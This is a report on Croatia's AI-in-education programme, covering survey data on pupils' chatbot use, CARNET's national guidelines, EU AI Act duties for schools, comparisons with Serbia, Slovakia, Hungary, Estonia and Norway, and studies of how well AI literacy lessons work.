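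CARNET's e-Schools programme is a precedent for continuing. It ran as a pilot from 2015 to 2018 and expanded to schools across the country after a favourable external evaluation. As of early December 2026, there was no known comparable successor to BrAIn and no known line in the state budget for the curriculum.

Participating schools promise to teach two years of the course, but a school that starts in September 2028 has only one school year left before the project ends. It would have to teach both years of the course in that time, or continue in 2029/30 after the project's training and support have ended.

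## How do pupils already use AI, and what rules apply in school?

Far more Croatian pupils use AI for schoolwork than take lessons about it. In BrAIn's own research on technology and wellbeing, 40–50% of secondary pupils said they used AI tools for learning almost every day. The national guidelines that CARNET published in 2026 are advisory, so schools and teachers decide what pupils may do. European law adds some binding duties, mostly for schools rather than pupils.

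### BrAIn's study of technology and wellbeing

The Catholic University of Croatia led a study of digital technologies and AI in education from January to May 2025. According to the university's *Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Increasingly Present in Education* (2026), 3,913 pupils, 924 parents or guardians and 382 teachers from 24 primary and 22 secondary schools completed questionnaires. The researchers also held 92 focus groups and interviewed 22 heads and 23 specialist staff.

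About 26% of primary pupils used AI for learning almost daily, compared with 40–50% of secondary pupils. They mostly used chatbots, to look up information, explain material and help with assignments. Cedefop reports the secondary figure as "daily" use, but the university found almost daily use. The university's release does not explain the 40–50% range, which may reflect differences between year groups or types of school.

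On average, pupils viewed digital technology at school positively and felt they had enough support. Parents also generally liked it but were warier of AI, mainly because they feared over-reliance and a loss of critical thinking. Participants also mentioned poorer concentration and superficial learning. Parents who knew more about technology and used it with their children more often were more positive.

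The survey can't establish whether AI use affects pupils' wellbeing, because it measured both at the same time. A pupil who sleeps badly may be using a chatbot late at night because she has fallen behind at school, or the late nights may have caused her to fall behind. BrAIn's planned long-term research could help to distinguish between these explanations if it follows the same pupils for several years.

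### How well do the figures represent the country?

The sample was large but not random. All 46 schools belonged to BrAIn, and they came from 16 of Croatia's 21 counties (counting Zagreb as one). The Catholic University of Croatia's *Data collection has begun within the pilot research of the BrAIn project* (2025) reports that the researchers started with 20 schools and invited any others that wanted to take part. Pupils at schools that volunteer for an AI project, and then for a study of it, may well use AI more than average.

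The large number of pupils also makes the results look more precise than they are. In a random sample of 3,913, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. But the study had about 85 pupils per school, and pupils at the same school share teachers, friends and habits. If only 5% of the variation in AI use were between schools, the margin would rise to about 3.6 points. This larger margin still doesn't account for the effect of schools choosing to take part.

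Two later Croatian surveys also found that AI use was common. In *Understanding and Using Artificial Intelligence in Croatian Schools*, Kralj and Dasović Šebalj (2026) surveyed 2,514 pupils for the association Partners in Learning, but they did not explain in their summary how they chose the pupils. *Umjetna inteligencija u osnovnoj školi* (2026) covers 567 pupils in grades 5 to 8. Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world's best education systems in PISA 2025* gives a figure for international comparison from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

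| Survey | Date | Who answered | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic University of Croatia | January–May 2025 | 3,913 pupils at BrAIn schools | almost daily for learning: about 26% of primary and 40–50% of secondary pupils |
| Kralj and Dasović Šebalj | November 2025 | 2,514 pupils, 72% of them aged 11 to 14 | "often or always": about 12% at ages 7 to 10, 52–55% in secondary groups |
| *Umjetna inteligencija u osnovnoj školi* | January 2026 | 567 pupils in grades 5 to 8 | 75.5% use AI tools |
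| PISA, in Estonian World | 2025 | 15-year-olds across the OECD | 46% use chatbots to help them learn at least weekly |

The surveys asked different questions, so the table does not show a trend. BrAIn's figure for near-daily use in secondary schools is about as high as the OECD's figure for weekly use, which suggests either that Croatian pupils are unusually heavy users or that the BrAIn schools were not typical. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation, listing Croatia among the countries where children use AI for a wider range of activities. Regular use is clearly common among Croatian secondary pupils, but the national share is uncertain and has probably risen since spring 2025.

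### Does AI help or weaken their learning?

The OECD added new data to this argument in September 2026, when it published the PISA 2025 results. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported an average science score of 509 for pupils who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments, and 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day. The 28-point gap takes account of pupils' socio-economic status.

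The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who used AI to summarise texts, write drafts or do research scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. The OECD equates this gap with about a year of schooling, but says the relationship is complex and depends on how pupils use AI and for what purpose.

The argument reached Croatian readers partly through foreign media. In November, Monitor.hr's *Između pomoći i zaglupljivanja* ("Between help and dumbing down") summarised a Deutsche Welle article that linked weaker results to excessive "cognitive offloading", or letting a machine do the thinking. The experts in the article considered a total ban unworkable and preferred controlled, critical use. The summary also states that 74% of young people use AI for school, but this figure is probably German, since the advice refers to a ninth grade and Croatian primary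 schools have only eight grades.

Croatians have mostly contributed opinions to the debate. Parents in the BrAIn study worried about AI's effect on critical thinking, while the teachers in Trilj said AI does not stop children from thinking if the teacher knows how to use it. No known Croatian study has compared how much pupils learn with and without AI.

The PISA gap does not prove that AI lowers scores. Pupils who find writing hard have more reason to ask a chatbot for a draft, and adjusting for family background does not remove this difference, because children from similar homes can have very different marks. Drafting essays with AI is also unlikely to lower science scores directly. More likely, it is partly a sign of how a pupil approaches schoolwork in general.

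It is reasonable to worry about pupils using AI for schoolwork, because a pupil who has it write a draft misses the practice of writing one. A pupil who asks a chatbot to explain a formula and then solves the problem alone still gets that kind of practice. Staksrud and colleagues interviewed teenagers who copied whole homework answers from AI, and others who limited their use because they were afraid of losing skills. Some of the teenagers wanted guidance on using AI properly instead of a ban. A school rule that treats all these uses alike will be too strict for some pupils and too lax for others.

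### CARNET's guidelines

CARNET announced its AI guidelines for primary and secondary schools on 22 April 2026. Cedefop dates them to February, which may be when CARNET completed the document. CARNET prepared them with the Catholic University and the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies, according to its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published* (2026). The guidelines draw on the 2024/25 research and on European and international policy.

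The main principle is that schools should use AI only where it clearly adds educational value, and under human supervision. Cedefop's examples include lesson planning, research projects, practice in basic skills, and speech-to-text tools for pupils who need them. The guidelines give each group a different role:

- Pupils should learn to use AI responsibly, openly and ethically.
- Teachers should decide where AI serves a teaching purpose, supervise its use and keep developing their own skills.
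- Heads should make sure that its use is safe, fair and lawful.
- Policymakers should provide suitable regulation and safeguards for personal data.
- Parents should receive guidance so that they can understand what the school is doing and take part.

The clearest rule is that teachers may use AI to write tests, give feedback and analyse results, but must make the final assessment themselves. CARNET's announcement and Cedefop's account include no specific rule on homework beyond honesty and openness, and neither mentions a minimum age. An earlier handbook for teachers, *Umjetna inteligencija u obrazovanju* (2024), offers part of one chapter for supervised work with children over 13, but this age limit applies only to the handbook's own material.

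*Preporuke za primjenu digitalnih tehnologija u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* (Merkaš, Ciboci Perša and colleagues, 2026), a companion set of recommendations on wellbeing, gives more practical advice, based on the BrAIn study. Eight of its 14 authors work at the Catholic University and six at CARNET. The part for teachers, BrAIn's *Kako primjenjivati digitalnu tehnologiju u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* (2026), recommends that pupils tell the teacher when they have used AI, state it in the work itself, compare its output with reliable sources, and keep personal or sensitive information out of chatbots. It also recommends that teachers label their own AI-assisted materials.

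The same text lists grading among the tasks that AI can help teachers with. This fits the guidelines only if "help" means a suggestion that the teacher checks before deciding.

Neither document is binding by itself. CARNET has no power to make rules for schools, and it describes the guidelines as recommendations and a "living document" that it will update. Their content becomes binding on pupils when a school includes it in its own rules or a teacher makes it a condition of an assignment. The wellbeing recommendations encourage schools to adopt rules on AI and to involve the people who must follow them.

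They also assume that most schools already have some rules on digital technology and AI. Yet in the survey of grades 5 to 8, 28.3% of pupils did not know when AI was allowed at school. Both may be true, because a school can post rules on its website that some pupils never hear about. Clearer rules might be popular. *Primjena umjetne inteligencije u obrazovanju* (Ivanković, 2025) found support for clear rules and sanctions among 280 young Croatians, although they were aged up to 35 and many had presumably left school.

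### An essay written partly with a chatbot

Suppose a 16-year-old named Ana has to write 600 words on whether her town should close its main square to cars. She asks a chatbot for arguments on both sides and writes most of the essay herself. The chatbot drafts one paragraph, about air pollution, and corrects her spelling. To make the essay more personal, she also pastes in a message from her aunt, who has asthma and runs a café on the square.

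1. **Permission.** Ana first needs to know what the teacher allows, which the national guidelines do not settle. If the aim is to practise finding arguments, the chatbot's list has already done part of the work. If the aim is to practise spelling, the list matters less and the corrections matter more.
2. **Personal data.** Ana should not have pasted in the message. Removing the name would not be enough if there is only one café on the square. She could have asked how traffic affects people with asthma without mentioning her aunt.
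3. **Checking.** The drafted paragraph contains the claim that pollution fell by 40% in similar towns. Ana can't find a source for it, so she deletes it.
4. **Declaration.** She adds a note: "I used a chatbot for a list of arguments, a first draft of the third paragraph and spelling. I removed a figure I could not confirm."
5. **Grading.** The teacher can ask Ana to explain the third paragraph or rewrite it in class. A chatbot may suggest comments, but the teacher decides the grade.

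If Ana hides the chatbot's help, the consequences depend on her school's rules, because the recommendations for teachers contain no penalty. A teacher who suspects this would do better to ask her about her argument and look at earlier drafts than to trust AI detection software, which sometimes flags pupils' own writing as AI-generated.

If the teacher lowers Ana's grade for help she declares but cannot detect help her classmates conceal, the class will soon learn not to declare help. The teacher can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which kinds of help will not lower the grade, and by having pupils write part of the essay in the classroom.

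### What European law requires of schools

The EU's AI Act lists the use of AI for assessment, admission and placement as high-risk, along with evaluating pupils' results to steer their learning and detecting cheating during tests. Ana's use of a chatbot for spelling is not on the list. The Act makes an exception for some systems with a narrow or preparatory role, but not if they profile people.

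A school that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must also keep the system's automatic records for at least six months and tell pupils when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system.

A teacher who pastes pupils' essays into a general chatbot and copies its grades into the register could create a bigger legal problem than one who uses a certified grading program. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as grading, may also take on the supplier's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, and few schools could meet those duties.

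BrAIn's recommendation system may also be high-risk, because it uses pupils' results to steer their learning. If so, CARNET, as the developer, would have most of the duties, but schools would still have those of a user.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer pupils' emotions at school, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use AI to score how bored a class looks on camera.

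The original text of the Act requires organisations that use AI to take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. In a school, this covers teachers and other employees who use AI in their work. The rule does not require schools to teach pupils about AI, so it does not make CARNET's curriculum compulsory.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the ban on emotion recognition and the literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025, and the high-risk duties in education were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for uses in education to 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training. Heads should check the current text of the Act on both points. The practical advice for everyday grading is the same either way, because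 CARNET's guidelines already leave the final decision to the teacher.

Data protection law applies regardless of these dates. A school that requires pupils to use a chatbot needs a legal basis for processing any personal data involved and must know what the supplier does with the data. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, Croatian law lets children give it themselves from age 16. A parent must consent for younger children, even if the tool accepts users from age 13. *EducationalAI Guide Summary* (2026), a Croatian-language guide for teachers and heads, sets out three legal checks: EU law, national and regional law, and the requirements of public bodies.

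### Where most pupils will learn the rules

If BrAIn's figures held for the whole country, about 60,000 to 75,000 secondary pupils would be using AI for learning almost every day. About 2,400 pupils were taking the elective in 2025/26, according to the rough estimate based on vocational schools. Pupils in the elective practise checking sources and judging their own use of AI, but at least 96% of near-daily users would not be taking it, even if everyone in the course used AI that often. For the pupils outside the course, the guidelines and their ordinary teachers matter more than the curriculum.

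In Kralj and Dasović Šebalj's survey, about 80% of pupils recognised that AI can be inaccurate or biased, and about 70% thought people should verify its output. Agreeing with this in a questionnaire is easier than checking a figure the night before an essay is due. Teachers can build the habit of checking by asking pupils to give sources and declare any AI use in ordinary homework.

Teachers are not equally ready to do so. Of the 399 teachers in the same research, 94% used AI at least occasionally, but only 55% felt confident with it. Most wanted to learn more, as did the teachers in BrAIn's study. A pupil may therefore have one teacher who bans chatbots, another who encourages them and a third who never mentions them.

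The wellbeing recommendations suggest discussing technology and AI during one of the class periods that form teachers hold with their own class, since a school can reach everyone this way. They also suggest a parents' meeting to explain the advice to families. BrAIn's *Preporuke za stručne suradnike* (2026) encourages pedagogues and other specialist staff to discuss the misuse of AI in schoolwork with pupils. A form teacher could hand out an essay like Ana's and have the class mark what she should check, declare or leave out. This would take one lesson and require no computers.

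## Was Croatia first in the region, and what have other countries chosen?

Croatia was not the first country in the region to teach pupils about AI. Serbia published an elective with a unit on machine learning in 2020 and added AI to compulsory primary school subjects in 2021, while Croatia's pilot began in autumn 2024. Croatia may still have been the first in the region to write a separate AI curriculum for every grade from the fifth onwards.

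### What Croatian officials have claimed

No known official source has claimed that Croatia led the region. Neither the ministry nor CroAI said so in Hina's February report. On the EU's skills platform, CARNET describes BrAIn as the first national, systemic initiative of its kind in Croatia. Cedefop used the word "pioneering" in a heading, but the article is about Croatia's own first AI curriculum.

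Croatia used the boldest official wording in its May 2026 note to the Council of the European Union, where it called the course "the first national AI curriculum" and placed it "among the earliest such initiatives in the EU". The first phrase must mean the first in Croatia rather than in the world, because the world's first would also be the EU's first, not merely among its earliest.

The EU wording is easier to defend, partly because Serbia is not a member and partly because "among the earliest" has no fixed limit. Austria, Belgium and Portugal were certainly earlier, as UNESCO's 2022 survey of government-endorsed AI curricula already included them. Hungary and Slovakia started later. Croatia came after a handful of the EU's 27 members, so it can reasonably call itself early.

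### Serbia's earlier lessons

Serbian grammar school pupils can take an elective called Modern Technologies in their third and fourth years. The third-year course has two lessons a week, or 74 a year, and covers online safety and privacy, smart cities, and AI, according to the official programme, ZUOV's *Савремене технологије*. *Savremene tehnologije*, a copy of the same text with page headers from Serbia's education gazette, is dated 2 June 2020.

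The AI theme is fairly technical. Pupils explain how some machine learning algorithms work, describe ways of exploring data, name suitable programming languages and software libraries, and judge the quality of a finished model. This requires more knowledge of methods than CARNET's outcomes for the same two years of school. But the Serbian programme is older than ChatGPT, and its list of topics doesn't include chatbots or invented references. Teachers decide how to divide the time among the three themes. If they split it equally, AI would get about 25 lessons in the third year. In the fourth year, pupils move on to business ideas, 3D printing and environmental data, with robotics as an option.

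Serbia reaches far more pupils through primary school. The OECD policy database entry *Veštačka inteligencija u osnovnom obrazovanju* dates the AI content in grades 7 and 8 to 2021. Ana Brnabić, then prime minister, had announced that AI would enter the primary curriculum on 1 September. She also pointed out in BIZLife's *Brnabic* that programming had been compulsory from grade 5 since 2017, so these pupils already had some preparation.

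According to Turulja and Kapo's *Comparative Analysis of AI Regulation in Education Across Western Balkan Countries*, two compulsory subjects in grade 7, Technology and Engineering and Computer Science, cover AI's role in daily life and its effects on people. In grade 8, pupils build simple school robots and control them using AI. The subjects have two lessons a week for all their content, and AI may take up only a few lessons a year. A Serbian education minister, Đukić Dejanović, also said in CorD Magazine that AI is taught in these two subjects.

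Turulja and Kapo note that Serbia's laws on primary and secondary education do not mention AI and that its schools lack specific guidelines. This is a fair criticism of Serbian policy, but it does not make Croatia first, since Croatia's curriculum is not based on an AI law either.

### When the claim could be true

Serbia belongs to the region on almost any definition. It borders Croatia, was part of Yugoslavia and lies in south-eastern Europe. It drops out only if "the region" means nearby EU members. The meaning of "such a curriculum" makes more difference:

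| Croatia was the first in the region to have... | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| official school lessons about AI | False | Serbia had an elective in 2020 and compulsory content in 2021 |
| AI lessons that every pupil must attend | False | Croatia's lessons are optional |
| a curriculum entirely about AI | Possible | Serbia teaches AI within wider subjects; Hungary's separate subject came later |
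| a continuous AI course from grade 5 to the end of secondary school | Possible | As above, but Croatia completed the series only in September 2026 |

Confirming either of the two possible claims would also require checking Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Bosnia and Herzegovina is a difficult case because Republika Srpska, the ten cantons of the Federation and the Brčko District each run their own schools, so a canton could have had an AI course before Croatia did without the country having a national one.

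A wider definition of the region could include Czechia, which also has an AI curriculum. It comes from AI dětem ("AI for children"), an independent organisation, so it is not a candidate for the first *national* curriculum. *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Primary and Secondary Schools* divides AI literacy into knowledge, skills and attitudes. Pupils collect, clean and label data, then build, test and improve simple AI programs. This is more hands-on than CARNET's outcomes for the last two years of secondary school.

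What the earlier countries tried matters more than the order in which they acted. When Croatia chose to teach AI as an elective, a neighbouring country already had compulsory lessons about it, in a language that Croatian teachers can read.

### Slovakia: new goals for every school

Croatia has presented BrAIn to other EU governments as an approach they could copy, and has offered to share its curriculum and guidelines. Several countries have chosen differently. Slovakia, for example, is changing what all pupils must learn, although more gradually than the headlines suggest.

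In *Študentov čaká nová realita, AI bude povinnou súčasťou vyučovania*, Kohár (July 2026) reported that AI would become a compulsory part of teaching, first in grammar schools and later in other secondary schools. The headline included a head teacher's comment that nobody knows how it will turn out.

In Slovakia, grammar schools come first only among secondary schools, because the Ministry of Education scheduled an updated primary curriculum for the first quarter of 2026. It then approved an amendment to the grammar school curriculum that takes effect on 1 September 2026, the day CARNET completed its series. The ministry says that under the amendment, pupils who finish grammar school should understand the principles of AI, judge whether it suits a task, check its output and state how far they used it. Schools with a mathematics track also have to explain how a program that follows set steps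 differs from a system that learns from data.

Slovakia's amendment sets goals and describes what a school-leaver should know. It does not create an AI subject, and the ministry's announcement sets no number of lessons. The ministry planned to add AI to vocational programmes by the end of 2026 and wants secondary schools to teach it systematically from 2027/28. Slovak grammar schools must therefore already work towards the goals, but some of their pupils may not notice much change for another year.

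The Slovak Ministry of Education sets out the thinking behind the reform in *AI v škole*. Informatics teachers would explain how AI works, and every subject would cover its uses and effects. For example, an art class could judge the quality of an AI-generated drawing, and a psychology or philosophy class could discuss how a machine that imitates emotions affects people's relationships. To make room in informatics, the ministry recommends moving some general digital skills, such as video editing, into other subjects.

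The ministry's main reason is that pupils will use AI whatever their schools decide. It considers bans ineffective because the tools are easy to get and their use is increasingly hard to detect. The ministry thinks teachers can do more good by showing pupils which work they can delegate and which skills they need to keep practising. It also wants lessons to start in primary school, before children form mistaken ideas about AI.

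Slovakia promised teachers at least two years to get used to AI and try it in class. The national plan started in September 2025, according to Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, so systematic teaching from September 2027 would give them exactly two years. Grammar schools, however, had only one year before the new goals took effect. The Slovak Ministry of Education has published teaching materials and is preparing training and a national framework of AI skills for teachers.

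### Hungary: twelve lessons for a whole year group

Hungary has created a separate subject, Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence, for grade 9 of its vocational schools. According to Cedefop, all vocational schools introduced it from the second semester of 2025/26. It takes 12 hours, and its completion is recorded in pupils' school reports.

Hungary's pilot, in autumn 2025, lasted ten hours and involved 60 vocational institutions and nearly 1,700 pupils. Many pupils already knew the basics and wanted to work on practical uses and real problems. Pupils and teachers also asked for more time, so the course gained two hours. CARNET, by contrast, added no lesson time after its pilot. Hungary next plans to develop material for particular occupations. Similar material would also help with the doubts of some Croatian vocational pupils.

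Hungary moved much faster than Croatia, going from pilot to national introduction in only a few months. Daily News Hungary's *Artificial intelligence to become a school subject in Hungary, but everybody’s concerned* reported warnings from teachers' unions and education experts that schools might not be ready. The government had trained about 100 teachers for the pilot and used materials from Logiscool, a private education company. A separate network of 46 "AI ambassadors", mostly from vocational training centres, advises schools.

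A decree published in November 2025 required all other Hungarian schools to introduce AI education by 31 December 2026. The government wanted pupils to understand how AI works, recognise its risks and manipulated information, and use it to learn and solve problems independently.

Hungary's 12-hour course provides more teaching across a year group than Croatia's elective of 35 lessons a year, because more pupils take it. In a year group of 100, Hungary's course provides 1,200 pupil-hours. If the lessons are equally long, about 34 of the 100 pupils would have to take Croatia's elective to match that. At Croatian schools that offer it, roughly one in ten does. Those pupils, however, have time for a project that would not fit into 12 hours.

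France is planning a smaller addition to an existing subject. According to Oslobođenje's *Umjetna inteligencija ulazi u škole, ova evropska zemlja mijenja program za srednjoškolce* (2026), Education Minister Édouard Geffray announced one extra hour on AI within digital science and technology for *seconde*, the first year of the general and technological *lycée*, when pupils are about 15. The hour would cover AI technology, algorithmic thinking, uses of AI, and ethical, legal and environmental questions. Geffray argued that pupils should master these tools instead of becoming their objects. The curriculum council still had to adapt the content, and the ministry had not set a starting date as of August 2026. Vocational schools would follow later, with versions for different fields.

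### Estonia: tools and training

Estonia's programme, AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe*), gives pupils AI tools to use in their ordinary subjects. President Alar Karis presented it in February 2025. It was due to start on 1 September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, aged roughly 16 to 18, and 3,000 teachers. Vocational schools and new tenth-graders were to join a year later. The state runs the programme with private companies, and technology firms such as OpenAI supply the tools. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and internet connections to Estonian schools in the 1990s.

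Teachers in AI Leap receive training and decide how AI fits into subjects such as history, chemistry or Estonian. The programme is not a school subject itself, so it has no fixed number of lessons. Estonia's government introduced it partly because it expects the country's competitiveness to depend on people who can work with AI. It also wanted schools to guide pupils' use of AI, which many had already started on their own.

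Estonia's planned first phase was nearly four times as large as Croatia's programme in early 2026, though Estonia has about a third of Croatia's population. Estonia could reach so many pupils quickly because it did not need to find a volunteer teacher and a free hour at every school. Its pupils also get the same tools whatever their parents can afford.

However, access to a chatbot does not teach pupils how it works. A pupil could use one every day for two years without learning why it invents references, unless a teacher explains. Estonia also depends on its suppliers, who can change their products and prices. Croatia hopes to reduce this risk by building its own virtual assistant. Pupils would use it only with their parents' consent, and it would not share sensitive data such as grades. But in May 2026 Croatian pupils still had no equivalent of the chatbot access Estonia had planned for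 autumn 2025.

### Norway: limits for younger pupils

On 19 June 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a near ban on generative AI for elementary school pupils (Reuters, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, 2026). Generative AI systems, which include chatbots, produce text, pictures or other content. The rules were to take effect in late August for grades 1 to 7, or ages 6 to 13 (Jungco, *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools*, 2026).

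Norway gives older pupils more freedom. Those aged about 14 to 16 may use AI cautiously and under supervision, and those in upper secondary school learn to use it appropriately, according to Developments Today's *Norway tightens school rules on generative AI*.

Støre mainly argued that AI makes it easier for young children to skip important steps in their education. The announcement followed a broad fall in Norwegian test scores and was part of a wider move away from screens. Norway banned smartphones in schools in 2024 and plans to keep children under 16 off social media. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that Støre also criticised earlier governments for giving digital media too much weight.

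The new rules are stricter and also change the approach. In 2024, the national education directorate (Udir) left the decision to school owners, which in Norway are mostly municipalities. Udir's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024) recommended shielding the youngest pupils, but also stressed the opportunities of AI tools and the need to learn to handle them. Under the new rules, a ten-year-old's access should depend much less on where the family lives.

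Norway's rules conflict with Croatia's curriculum mainly in grades 5 to 7. In Croatia, a ten-year-old who joins the extracurricular activity can make a story or picture with ready-made prompts. A Norwegian ten-year-old generally could not do this at school. Norwegian pupils could still learn about AI without using it, for example by sorting examples on paper, discussing false news and studying why AI systems make mistakes. They might also be able to train an image classifier, which is not generative AI, but this depends on how widely the rules apply. Reuters describes them as limits on generative tools, while Developments Today refers to AI tools in general.

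Other governments share part of Norway's concern but have not adopted its solution. According to *Rončević v Bruslju*, Slovenia's education minister, Borut Rončević, told EU colleagues that AI cannot replace teachers or independent thinking, and called for stronger basic knowledge together with responsible use. CARNET takes a similar position in its guidelines for Croatian schools.

A school rule also doesn't apply at home, where children may still be able to use a chatbot and no teacher can see which steps they skip. Norwegian schools can respond by having younger pupils do more of their writing in class, but the schools will have fewer chances to show these pupils how to check a chatbot's answers.

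### The four designs side by side

| | Croatia: elective | Slovakia: compulsory goals | Estonia: tools and training | Norway: limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilot in 2024/25; all grades from the fifth by September 2026 | Grammar schools from September 2026; systematic teaching planned for 2027/28 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Pupils | Grade 5 to the end of secondary school | Primary and secondary, in stages | Grades 10 and 11 at first | Strictest in grades 1 to 7 |
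| Time or scope | Up to 35 lessons a year | No set number of lessons | Use in ordinary subjects | Near ban, then supervised use |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Not a subject | Yes, as a rule on use |
| Main reason | Pupils lacked a structured path to AI literacy | Pupils will use AI anyway and need guidance | Competitiveness and better habits | Young children may skip basic learning |

Croatia's elective gives interested pupils time for long projects, and Croatia can revise it without changing any other subject, but most pupils never take it. Slovakia's approach should eventually reach everyone, but it requires teachers who did not volunteer to teach the material, and without a set number of lessons some may cover it in an afternoon. Estonia's approach is fast and gives pupils equal access to tools, but it makes the country more dependent on technology companies and does not guarantee that pupils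 learn how the tools work. Norway protects the years in which children learn to read, write and calculate, but leaves more of their early experience of AI to their families. A country could also combine these approaches. Croatia, for example, could limit AI tools in grades 5 and 6 and keep its lessons for those grades, mostly by replacing the chatbot exercises with the card games and sorting tasks that CARNET already suggests.

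## Does teaching children about AI work?

Lessons about AI can improve what pupils know about it and how they use it, at least in the short term. It is much less clear how long the gains last, or whether pupils get better at telling a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. No known study has tested this with pupils who take CARNET's curriculum.

Whether AI tutors improve results in subjects such as mathematics is a separate question. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) found a modest average benefit in 18 studies of tutoring programs in US schools. However, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* found severe publication bias across 67 meta-analyses, meaning favourable results were more likely to be published.

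### The average effect

Researchers usually express the benefit of a course as an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If pupils who took a course average 14 points on a test, other pupils average 12 and the standard deviation is 4, the effect size is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

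*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis, combined 57 effect sizes from 16 articles about AI classes in schools. The average effect size was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.24. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pupil who took such a class would do better than about 81% of pupils who did not.

An ordinary course probably helps less than the average in the meta-analysis suggests. If this field has the same publication bias as research on AI and learning in general, that average leaves out unsuccessful courses. The meta-analysis also presents the lack of a significant difference between school levels as a sign that AI classes work consistently in different settings, but with only 16 articles, it could easily have missed a real difference between primary and secondary pupils.

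Individual studies can produce much larger figures. *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* compared two groups of primary pupils (93 in total), one of which had science and technology lessons that included AI. After adjustment for earlier scores, the difference between the groups accounted for 63% of the remaining variation in AI literacy and 20% in computational thinking, which involves breaking a problem into steps that a computer can follow. One possible reason for the gap is that the AI literacy measure was closer to what the lessons covered, since tests limited to what pupils have just been taught nearly always show large effects.

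Pupils also learn some parts of the subject more easily than others. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner gave 83 German ninth-graders a test of machine learning concepts before and after lessons based on working with data. The pupils improved on handling data and on the steps of building a model, but most of their ideas about how a model works inside did not change. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a test on the same concepts twice.

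This result is fairly encouraging for the exercises in which Croatian pupils collect pictures and train an image classifier, but it also suggests that these exercises are not enough by themselves. A pupil may learn that poor pictures lead to poor answers and still believe that the program looks up each new picture in a stored collection.

### Do pupils learn to question a chatbot?

The most relevant study for Croatian lessons on chatbots comes from a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils also discussed faulty answers and practised improving prompts in small groups, on topics unrelated to the later test.

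Two days later, both groups had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste them into the chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts without telling the pupils. To give an invented example, a problem about why a steel ship floats and a steel nail sinks might come with the prompt "Why does it float?"

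Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group (effect size 0.80). Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 (effect size about 0.3), so the workshop changed how pupils used the chatbot more than it improved their answers.

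Pupils who took the workshop were somewhat better at telling good prompts from poor ones, but the difference could easily have been chance. The clearer benefit was that they could replace a good suggested prompt with their own without losing points. When pupils in the comparison group did this, their answers were about four points worse than when they kept the suggested prompt.

Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, and the researchers had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker on average, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The researchers also analysed the data as if each pupil had been placed in a group separately, although whole classes were placed together, so the results are less certain than the published figures suggest.

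An Estonian experiment had a stronger design but was much smaller. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils to read one of two texts. The longer one explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, and pupils spent about four minutes on it. The shorter one contained only a general introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer that they could accept or reject. Half of the answers were wrong.

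| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
| Right decisions overall | 57% | 63% |

The increase in rejecting correct answers was statistically significant, but the difference in accepting wrong ones was not. The pupils had become more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at judging its answers. Pupils who took longer to decide also tended to reject more answers, both correct and wrong. However, with only 36 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only very large benefits, so it does not prove that the text was useless.

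The French pupils may have done better because they practised, while the Estonian pupils only read. The studies also differed in age group, task and length, so this is only a plausible explanation. It fits CARNET's preference for practical work over lectures. The main lesson for teachers from the Estonian study is to include some correct answers when pupils practise checking a chatbot. If every example contains a mistake, pupils can get full marks by distrusting everything.

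Neither study can show whether the effects last. Puppart and Aru tested pupils immediately, and studies that test pupils months later seem to be rare. Larger trials should help. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), a University of Zurich trial is randomly assigning Swiss schools to a brief training course in using AI. The trial runs until the end of 2028 and covers pupils' apprenticeship applications, mock interviews and what they do after compulsory school. The AEA RCT Registry's *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* describes a Chinese trial of a single 45-minute module with about 3,000 pupils. It was due to end in July 2026, but no results were known by early December.

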